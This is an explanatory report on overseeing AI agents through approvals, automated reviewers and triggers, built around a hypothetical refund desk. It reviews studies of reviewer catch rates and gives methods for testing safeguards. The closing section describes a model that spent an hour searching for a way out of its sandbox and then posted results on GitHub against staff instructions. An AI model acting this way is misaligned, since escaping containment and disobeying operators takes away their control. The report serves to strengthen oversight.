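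More independent work is beginning to appear. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several approval systems for coding agents, including auto mode. It runs auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, so the comparison is better evidence about Anthropic's rules and design than about the product its customers use.

The case for automated review is strongest where the alternative is no review, or a person who clicks "approve" without reading. In Anthropic's own experiment, the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. But Anthropic says someone who already checks every action carefully may be less safe after switching to auto mode, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

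The refund shop can get much of the benefit without relying on the reviewer for its largest risks. It could keep its fixed rules and staff approvals, and use an automated reviewer only on refunds that would otherwise go out unchecked. The reviewer could send a refund to staff but never release one that a rule had stopped. It might have flagged the $45 heater refund because the customer had spent the evening in hospital. If it hadn't, the refund would have gone out, as it did before.

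## How well do people judge what a trigger sends them?

A trigger protects the shop only if the person it brings in can tell a bad refund from a good one. Earlier calculations assumed that reviewers were right at least 90% of the time, or caught four in five wrongful deletions. Reviewers did far worse in the largest direct test of people approving an agent's actions.

### A test with 1,053 people

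Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, where it asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

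The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. So they helped least with the commands that auto mode had missed, although six cases are too few to give an exact rate.

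At the refunds desk, a catch rate as low as 13.6% would make most reviews cost more than they save. Suppose the average held refund is $230 and 5% of held refunds are wrong. A reviewer who catches every wrong refund saves the shop an average of $11.50 per review, so a $4 review pays for itself if the reviewer catches more than about 35% of the wrong refunds. At 13.6%, each review saves about $1.56 on average, which is less than the $4 it costs.

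The shop could easily overlook this problem, because a reviewer who approved all of those refunds would still be right 95% of the time. To judge its reviewers, it needs to know what share of the wrong refunds they catch.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were just those who clicked fastest, tiredness explains less of the drop.

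There are other reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to a refunds desk. The testers weren't protecting their own files, so a mistake had no consequences for them. The test also used only one kind of prompt, a command to a computer, and a request to send $350 to a named card is probably easier to judge. The participants are described as "paid developers" in a chart from Anthropic but as professional testers in the article, so it is unclear how well they could read such commands.

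Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. The company also has an interest in the result, so an independent repeat with people working on their own projects would be more convincing. Still, the testers missed more than six in seven clearly dangerous commands, and these limitations seem unlikely to explain all of that.

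### What do approval rates show?

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

That is probably true of many users, but the 97% doesn't prove it. If 1 in every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly those would approve 99.9%. The 39% suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger, because a user can reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem or reject one because they have changed their mind.

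*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers may see agents go in the wrong direction more often than they see them attempt dangerous commands, but the survey suggests that supervising an agent mostly means keeping it on task.

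The survey also covered seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of the respondents, 64% often approved the agent's requests for at least one of these kinds without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Volunteers recruited online reported these habits themselves. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. The true share could be higher, since few people like to admit to approving things without reading them.

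Many users also avoid some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Approval rates exclude actions that never produced a prompt.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed, and a few reports had both problems. One agent asked for approval to run "python3 setup.py", which even an attentive reviewer can't judge without opening the file.

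### Did manual approval lead to more harm?

Anthropic's comparison of sessions flagged by its safety systems, mentioned earlier, covered only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was, with overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

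The earlier figures, 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, are the shares of sessions with harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they don't show which mode caused more harm overall. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions (2.4% of 3,000, or 72) than manual mode (6.3% of 1,000, or 63), despite its lower percentage. This could happen if auto mode sessions were longer and gave the systems more to flag. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

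The sample also probably leaves out many businesses, since it includes only accounts that had opted in. Someone about to change a live database might well switch to manual approval, which would put the riskiest work in the manual group. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence that manual approval makes harm more likely.

### How does supervision change with experience?

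Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops, with a median of about 45 seconds.

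Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching the work and stepping in rather than approving each action. That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The approval data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February was using Claude Code about five times a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let it run.

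Claude sorted a sample of the study's interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't a separate category among the common reasons, and the study doesn't show whether the interruptions prevented harm.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic breaks these questions down by task complexity, not by the user's experience. In 35% of the stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. The study doesn't measure whether these were the right moments to stop.

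In a separate sample from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude labelled the data and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic argues from this evidence that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It says the important thing is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The argument is reasonable for software, because programmers can test the work and often undo it before release. It applies poorly to refunds, because even an experienced supervisor can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

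### A field experiment in customer service

The closest evidence to the refunds desk comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that answered routine customer chats, while still handling other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled every chat without the agent.

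The agent could pass a chat to its supervisor when one monitoring program detected a request beyond the agent's abilities or another detected signs that the customer was frustrated. Supervisors could also take over whenever they chose.

Routine chats became about 15% shorter for workers with the agent, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. There was no clear change in how often customers came back with the same problem within a week. These overall results are reliable because Alibaba assigned the workers at random.

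Wang and colleagues then split the agent's chats by how they ended up with a person, and compared each with a similar chat that a worker had handled alone:

| What happened | Chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reached a technical limit | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer had grown upset | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
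| Worker chose to step in | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(The published text gives slightly different figures for length, such as 64.6% shorter in the last row, because it reads changes in the logarithm of a chat's length as if they were percentages. The table converts them.)

Handing a chat over to a person after a technical failure worked well. These chats took longer, but customers rated them about the same as chats that a person had handled from the start. Handovers made after the customer had become upset did badly on every measure.

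The second comparison is less fair than it looks, though. Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the type of problem and how irritated and urgent the first message was. But every customer in the "upset" row then became upset, whereas many of the matched customers presumably stayed calm. Upset customers would give lower ratings even if the worker handled the chat perfectly after taking over. Where workers chose to step in, they may have picked chats they thought they could save, which would skew that comparison too.

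Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put less effort into chats that seemed beyond saving. After taking over from the agent, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages to upset customers, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure and 9.9 when they had stepped in on their own initiative. They also offered upset customers fewer solutions and asked them for less information, but showed similar empathy. They sent only about 10% fewer messages, so reduced effort probably explains just part of the result.

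Timing is probably more important. The frustration detector usually fired late in the chat, after the customer had gone through several useless exchanges. It had too little lead time, in the sense used for spending limits. Workers who stepped in on their own did so much earlier.

The refund shop could bring in a person when a customer asks the same question twice, instead of waiting for angry language. This would cause more false alarms, but a $4 review costs little compared with losing a customer over a broken kettle. The Taobao experiment doesn't test whether this earlier trigger would raise ratings.

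The last row of the table shows that when nobody stepped in, customers gave much lower ratings, even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. A shop that measured only whether the agent had resolved each case wouldn't notice their dissatisfaction.

### Why do reviewers miss things?

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people who run chemical plants and aircraft struggle to supervise machines that usually work. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People get less practice at taking over as the machine improves.

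*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Bainbridge cites experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. She concludes that software rather than people must watch for unlikely faults. A reviewer who reads the agent's log all afternoon in case something looks wrong has the kind of job she describes.

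This gets worse when mistakes are rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they're searching for when there is little of it to find. At 20 reviews a day, with 5% of held refunds wrong, a reviewer sees one wrong refund a day. If a better agent cuts the share to 0.5%, the reviewer sees one every two working weeks. The shop is safer overall, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

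*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. An approval request is such a suggestion, because the agent has already decided that the customer should get the money. Bainbridge adds that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Being busy also makes careful review harder, and the Taobao workers were handling about three chats at once.

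*Alarm fatigue* sets in when people get so many false alarms that they stop taking alarms seriously. Approval prompts can have the same effect, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this pattern, although that experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from boredom, tiredness or differences between the testers.

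Taking over is also slow. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that knowledge, and must either act on very little information or spend time catching up. On the refunds desk, a reviewer faces the same choice when taking over a conversation after 30 messages, by which point the customer has already explained the problem twice.

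Reviewers' skills also fade. Those who see only the agent's difficult cases may forget what an ordinary refund looks like, and new staff may never learn. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her argument through published cases and found that faster and more reliable technology had not removed the problems she described.

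Her hardest problem, which has no obvious solution, arises when a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person. The person checking it can't reliably tell which decisions are wrong, only whether they look acceptable. Staff can still check most refunds by reading the order and the complaint, but the problem may arise with an agent that detects fraud from patterns across thousands of accounts.

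### Which remedies have people tested?

Telling people about the danger is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents clearly didn't make this group careful, though it probably doesn't cause carelessness.

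Fewer prompts should help if repetition is the problem. Anthropic's experiment suggests the benefit would be limited, because testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in the session. Raising the catch rate from 5% back to that level would be a big improvement, but testers would still miss about five in six dangerous commands.

How a designer cuts the number of prompts also matters. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some participants approved individual actions, some had a model review them, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either other method. In most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action while the agent was running. People can therefore decide poorly both when writing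 general rules and when answering individual requests.

Reviewing plans looks promising because people engage with them. Instead of answering 60 requests, a manager could approve one plan to refund 60 faulty heaters at $45 each to the original cards. The payment service would have to hold anything outside the plan, such as a 61st heater or a new card. But a mistake in the plan could cost $2,700 instead of $45, so the manager needs time to read it.

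Nobody has shown that people catch more harmful actions this way. The 39% rejection rate measures disagreement, not detection of harm. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming work at points during a task to confirming it only at the end, but this preference doesn't show that they made better decisions.

*Clearer requests* have somewhat better support. Kodathala and colleagues' request cards helped language models, but the test included no people. In the developer survey, those who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action with little scrutiny, including destructive commands. Having something concrete to look at may have helped them. Careful people could also be more likely to do both, though being a careful code reviewer in general made no clear difference.

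*Asking for a reason* is meant to stop people approving by reflex. Bainbridge describes an older version of this, making plant operators log readings, and warns that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Reviewers asked for a "reason for approval" could likewise soon be writing "looks fine" without checking. A better question would be one they have to look at the evidence to answer, such as what the customer's photo shows. No published study seems to have measured whether such questions help people supervise agents.

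*Regular practice* would keep reviewers familiar with ordinary cases. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The Taobao workers got such practice because they kept handling other chats themselves. Their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points, and they switched away from the chats less often. This small benefit to the customers they served directly doesn't show that practice made them better supervisors. Wang and colleagues think specialist supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but could lose their skills and become exhausted from constantly dealing with angry customers.

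*Planted test cases* put a known mistake in front of the reviewer from time to time. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can measure how many mistakes people catch, but not that it makes them more alert, because each tester saw only one planted mistake and Anthropic didn't test them again.

Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop could reduce that risk by telling staff that some requests are tests and revealing each test after they decide on it. The payment service would also have to recognise the tests, so that an approved one never pays out.

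Ten planted refunds over a month would cost about $40 in review time. A reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes would probably stop about eight of them, while one who performs like Anthropic's testers would stop one or two. Ten cases are too few to distinguish a 75% catch rate from an 85% one, but they are enough to show whether a reviewer is approving almost everything.

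## How are triggers tested?

A trigger can fire correctly without preventing anything, so testers need to know whether it fires when it should, whether it fires in time, whether the reviewer decides well, and whether the stop takes effect.

Suppose the shop's rules hold 95% of dangerous refunds for review, reviewers refuse 60% of those, and the payment service enforces 99% of the refusals. Held refunds aren't paid until a reviewer decides, so a slow review doesn't let any through. The shop then stops about 56% of dangerous refunds (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.99), but a team that tested only the rules would report 95%.

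Out of 100 dangerous refunds, 5 never reach a reviewer, reviewers approve 38, and fewer than one is paid despite a refusal. A perfect rule would raise the share stopped to only 59%, while reviewers who caught 80% of the dangerous refunds held for them would raise it to 75%. If the trigger were an alarm that reached staff in time in 70% of cases, the shop would stop only about 40%. The reviewers' 60% catch rate has to be measured on refunds that the rule holds, because those may be harder to judge than the average refund.

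A trigger can also bring in a person too early. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with human input, examined 13 tasks where agents succeeded without the input but failed with it. A language model judged that the input came too early in seven and was redundant or distracting in the other six. Timing is hard to score, since Modgil's three annotators barely agreed on when to step in.

### Tests around a limit

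The easiest tests use invented cases just below, at and just above a threshold. The rule that holds refunds above $200 could be tested with refunds of $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01. The payment service should pay the first two and hold the third. If a programmer wrote "$200 or more" by mistake, only the $200.00 test would reveal it. *DSpec2Test* (2026), which describes a tool for generating software tests, notes that off-by-one errors often occur at such edges. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) requires all three tests for each fixed number that a program compares with an input.

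Some limits depend on what has already happened. In an example from *AdaT²* (2026), a bank customer asks an agent to raise the daily cash-machine limit on a card. The right response depends on whether the agent has already raised it in the past 24 hours. Similarly, once the shop has paid out $9,950, a $50 refund can still go out but a $50.01 refund must wait. The tester has to set the running total as well as the refund amount.

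Invented cases can also test whether the stop works. *KedgeFlow* (2026) tested a control system for company agents by replacing the agent with a program that always made the forbidden request, so the result didn't depend on whether a model happened to misbehave. In one test an attacker forged an approval, and in another the attacker changed the target after a genuine approval. Neither action took effect.

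Testers should also check that the software allows valid actions. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), an environment for trading agents, pairs each change the software must block with a valid action it must allow, and passed all 250 tests. Such tests show that software follows its specification in the cases its designers thought of, but not that $200 is a sensible limit or that the software will recognise an injury in a customer's message.

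### Replaying old cases

The shop can run a new rule over last year's refunds and see which ones it would have held. *RePolicy* (2026) used this method to compare safety models on 7,369 recorded runs, without carrying out any of the actions. Replaying old cases gives a good estimate of how much work a rule would make for reviewers and how many known mistakes it would have caught. It can't show how many undiscovered mistakes the rule would have caught, because the records list those as successes.

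A recording also can't show what would have happened after a stop. If the rule would have held a refund at the agent's 12th step, the recorded steps after that come from a run in which nothing stopped the agent. With the refund held, the agent might have waited or tried to send store credit instead.

The records may also lack information needed to test the rule. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) sets six preconditions for replaying a decision under changed conditions, one of which concerns the permissions and policy at the time. The shop's night-time rule holds refunds above $50 when nobody is signed in at the desk, so the shop can't replay the rule on past refunds unless the records show whether anyone was signed in.

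### Running silently beside live work

In a silent run, also called *shadow mode*, the trigger reads live cases and records what it would have done, but stops nothing. This can reveal problems that don't appear in old data.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. They set its threshold to catch 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. On test images from the original data, it caught 92% and correctly cleared 69% of the others. When they then ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new clinic visits, it flagged all of them.

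The patients differed somewhat from the earlier ones, but the main cause of the failure was the change in image format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the model's ability to tell the two groups apart. A refund agent that checks photos could fail in the same way if an update to the shop's website changed the image format, and replaying old photos wouldn't reveal the problem.

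The doctors in this trial never saw the predictions, which kept patients safe but meant the trial could not show whether the predictions would have improved the doctors' decisions. A silent run at the shop would likewise show which refunds the rule would hold, but not what reviewers would do with them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found that silent trials vary widely in method and have no agreed standard.

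Silent runs also reveal gaps in the rules. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends them for finding kinds of action that nobody listed and ambiguous policies. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found faults in how upgraded components retried failed actions. These faults appeared only under live timing, never in isolated tests.

A silent run with no alerts is harder to interpret. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) built a monitor for an agent system that sometimes turned its own errors into believable reports. On its first live run, the monitor wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources. Wu fixed that the same day, and the monitor then ran silently for 26 days without an alert. It also raised none in 12 days of live operation.

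An absence of alerts could mean that nothing went wrong, that the monitor couldn't recognise what did, or that it wasn't properly connected. Wu had committed in advance to reporting the share of correct alerts as undefined if there were no alerts, because zero out of zero isn't 100%. Wu's monitor had two connection faults. It had never loaded the setting that would switch it from silent to live, and after Wu repaired that, its verdicts still arrived too late to affect the quality scores they were supposed to lower. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a useful safeguard, which is to show administrators both the rules they have saved and the rules the software is enforcing.

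Wu also tested the detectors by switching off the one responsible for each of six known failures. Each failure then went undetected, which showed that its detector was needed to catch it. With the detectors on, the monitor caught all six failures but none of four new kinds. One person built, ran and judged this system with help from Claude, so the results are more useful as a list of things to check than as typical failure rates.

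After a silent run, the shop can switch the trigger on for a small share of refunds, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) recommends for new rules. The shop can then see for the first time how the agent, customers and reviewers respond to real stops.

### Planted cases and drills

Airports test baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that these pictures are used to measure screeners' performance and give them feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get because real weapons are uncommon.

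What a planted refund tests depends on where it enters the system. If an invented customer sends in a forged photo, the shop tests the agent, the rule, the reviewer and the payment service together. A fake request placed directly in the review queue tests only the reviewer. (The agent may also recognise a plant, as GPT-6 Astra seemed to suspect in OpenAI's scope test.)

Planting errors frequently makes reviewers look better than they are. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. A shop that plants one bad refund in every five requests will probably overestimate the share of bad refunds its reviewers catch on an ordinary day. But if it plants only one a week, it will need most of a year to collect 40 results.

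Frequent planted targets may still be good training. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms.

A drill can test what happens when nobody answers. The shop could submit a $350 test refund on a Friday evening and tell the staff not to respond. The payment service should hold the money, the manager should get a message, and the request shouldn't be approved automatically when its time limit expires. Another drill could stop the agent, restart the software and try to reuse an old approval.

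Drills can also expose safeguards that fail together. Wu's monitor ran on the same computer as the program that checked whether the monitor was working, so neither could raise an alarm when the computer was off. A drill shows how the system copes with the failure the shop rehearses, but not how often that failure will happen.

### The same action with and without permission

A useless reviewer can score high on ordinary accuracy. If a test contains 90 attacks and 10 harmless actions, a reviewer that blocks everything scores 90%. *Paired tests* prevent this by presenting the same action twice, once with authorisation and once without. For example, an employee may refund $75 while the manager's permission is active, but not after the manager withdraws it. A reviewer that always gives the same answer gets half the cases right, but never both cases in a pair.

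Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built 50 scenarios covering refunds, medical records, software releases and other work. Each scenario presents the same action in four cases, two authorised and two forbidden, that differ only in the evidence about permission. Three security experts labelled the 200 cases and agreed unanimously on 186. The main test used 160 cases and ran each approved action in a simulated environment.

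| Automated reviewer | Forbidden actions carried out (of 80) | Authorised actions carried out (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, asked for detailed findings | 0 | 10 |
| The same, forced to use a fixed format | 0 | 71 |

Qwen3Guard looks for harmful content, and most forbidden actions in the test contained none. In the second-last row, Qwen3.5-9B let no forbidden action through when asked for detailed findings, but mostly because its answers were unreadable and the software blocked the action whenever it couldn't read a decision. The model properly refused only 22 of the 80 forbidden actions, yet a test made up entirely of forbidden actions would have given it a perfect score.

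Jing and colleagues also tested reviewers on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control rules, of which 448 were forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one forbidden request and refused 10 authorised ones. Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer and requiring both to approve removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 authorised requests.

On this mix of requests, the second reviewer is worth adding only if a wrong approval costs more than 171 times as much as a wrong refusal. More than a third of the requests were forbidden. If only 1% were, their formula would put the ratio at about 9,900. (That figure rests on a single wrong approval, so it could easily be very different in another test.)

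Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, give each pair a score of

C = (1 - D) × A,

where D is 1 if the forbidden action happens and A is 1 if the authorised one does. C is therefore 1 only when the system gets both right. Reviewers that recognised only the category of sensitive data blocked most of the forbidden releases but scored zero, because they also blocked the authorised ones. A version that identified the particular item and enforced its permission in software was right on about 99% of pairs.

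The researchers also split protected information among several agents' messages, so that no message contained all of it. A system that checked the messages separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while one that checked them together allowed none. Each system allowed 459 of 480 authorised actions. Because the researchers had arranged the pieces, the test shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. When models wrote the messages, another model reassembled the forbidden item in only 3 of 60 pairs. The shop should include a similar test in which a customer splits a $390 claim into two requests for $195.

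A reviewer can also fail by repeating an old answer after the facts change. Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, tested for this in a system that labels medical research data. Their control program always repeated its original answer. It was right on every original case, but when they changed the decisive evidence, it never got both versions of a case right. This shows that ordinary accuracy can hide the failure. They didn't run the test on their language models, so it doesn't show how often models fail this way.

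For agents that decide when to ask a person, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a score called Ask-F1. It combines *precision*, the share of questions that were relevant, with *recall*, the share of obstacles that the questions resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that never asks scores zero. One that asks 50 questions, five of them relevant, and resolves all five obstacles in a task has 100% recall but only 10% precision, so it scores 18%.

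### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the shop tests the trigger on 300 dangerous refunds and it catches them all. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

This is the reasoning behind the 3/n rule of thumb, or *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30, and adds that a count of zero means little unless somebody looked properly. Wu's six cases were not a random sample, but even if they had been, catching all six would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 39%.

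The trials also have to be independent. Running ten forged photos through the system 30 times each makes 300 trials, but may reveal little more about other forgeries than running each photo once. Jing and colleagues therefore grouped their results by scenario when they compared reviewers.

Small samples leave the true miss rate uncertain even when they include some misses. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's auto mode came from nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Estimating a rate near 17% to within four percentage points would take about 340 cases.

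Live work supplies plenty of harmless cases for measuring false alarms but few dangerous ones for measuring misses. If 1 in every 1,000 actions is dangerous, testers would need about 300,000 actions to collect 300 dangerous ones, and would still have to identify them. Testers therefore need planted or invented cases, even though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Choosing a threshold from the errors

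Lowering a threshold usually reduces misses and increases false alarms. Suppose an automated reviewer gives each refund a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the shop tries four thresholds on 10,000 past refunds, 200 of which were wrong. Suppose also that a review costs $4, a missed error costs $80, and human reviewers are always right.

| Hold refunds with a score of at least | Wrong refunds missed | Good refunds held | Total reviews | Total cost |
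|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2,940 | 3,130 | $13,320 |
| 50 | 30 | 784 | 954 | $6,216 |
| 70 | 80 | 196 | 316 | $7,664 |
| 90 | 120 | 29 | 109 | $10,036 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches another 50 wrong refunds, which saves $4,000 and adds $2,552 in review costs. Lowering it again to 30 saves only another $1,600 and adds $8,704 in review costs, so 50 is the best of these settings.

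If reviewers catch only 60% of the wrong refunds they see, the cost is $11,656 at a cut-off of 50 and $11,504 at 70, so the higher cut-off becomes slightly cheaper. The shop needs to measure what share of wrong refunds its reviewers catch before it can set the trigger properly.

Testing a trigger also requires enough cases near each cut-off. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compared five settings on 20 cases. The strictest setting set off the rule in 75% of cases and the loosest in 60%, a difference of only three cases, and two of the settings gave identical results. After choosing a setting, the shop should measure its error rates on different cases, because the setting may have done well on the original ones partly by chance.

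### Testing again after a change

A new model, tool or workload can make an old test result misleading. Suppose a better agent makes 50 wrong refunds in 10,000 instead of 200, and the suspicion score separates good refunds from bad ones as well as before. If reviewers are always right, the cheapest cut-off in the table rises from 50 to 70, because a refund that scores 60 is now less likely to be wrong. Keeping the cut-off at 50 would cost about $3,950, compared with $2,520 at 70.

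An agent can use new tools to bypass a trigger without changing the trigger's error rates on old cases. If the shop lets the agent issue gift cards, tests on card refunds will still pass even if no rule covers gift cards. Wu's monitor had a related fault. Its list of failure labels no longer matched the ones other programs used, so it would have recorded no serious problem on a day when all those programs failed.

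A change that improves overall results can still introduce new errors. In one comparison, Jing and colleagues changed Qwen3.5-9B from giving a simple decision to giving detailed findings in a fixed format. The number of authorised actions carried out rose from 60 to 71, but the new version refused two that the old one had allowed. One was a $75 refund to the original card, within an employee's active $100 limit.

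Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of authorised requests before making a change and requiring every one to keep working afterwards, regardless of any success on other requests. The new version must also give readable decisions and still block the forbidden requests. The refund shop could keep a few dozen pairs of authorised and forbidden requests, such as an $80 refund to the original card and the same refund to a stranger's card, and run them after every update.

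Those pairs would reveal many software faults but not a change in workload or staff. Before the December rush, the shop should also repeat the silent run on fresh refunds and plant some cases while the desk is busy. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad refunds on a quiet morning may catch far fewer with 30 requests waiting.

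## Where does oversight by exception fail?

Oversight by exception assumes that if no trigger has fired, nothing is wrong. The refund shop's manager relies on this every evening when she sees no alerts and goes home.

The more likely the triggers are to fire when something goes wrong, the more a manager can infer from a quiet day, when none fire. Suppose the agent does serious damage on 1 day in 100, the triggers fire on 80% of those days, and there are no false alarms. Out of 1,000 days, 10 are bad and the triggers catch 8 of them. That leaves 992 quiet days, 2 of them bad, so the chance that a quiet day was bad is about 0.2%, compared with 1% for any day. If no rule covers that kind of damage, all 10 bad days are quiet and the chance stays at 1%, but the manager sees the same lack of alerts.

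A long record without incidents may also reflect the limits of past agents more than the strength of the safeguards. OpenAI gives an example from its internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a way out and found one. Earlier models had given up when blocked, so nobody had discovered the weakness. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it.

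### Twelve weeks without an alarm

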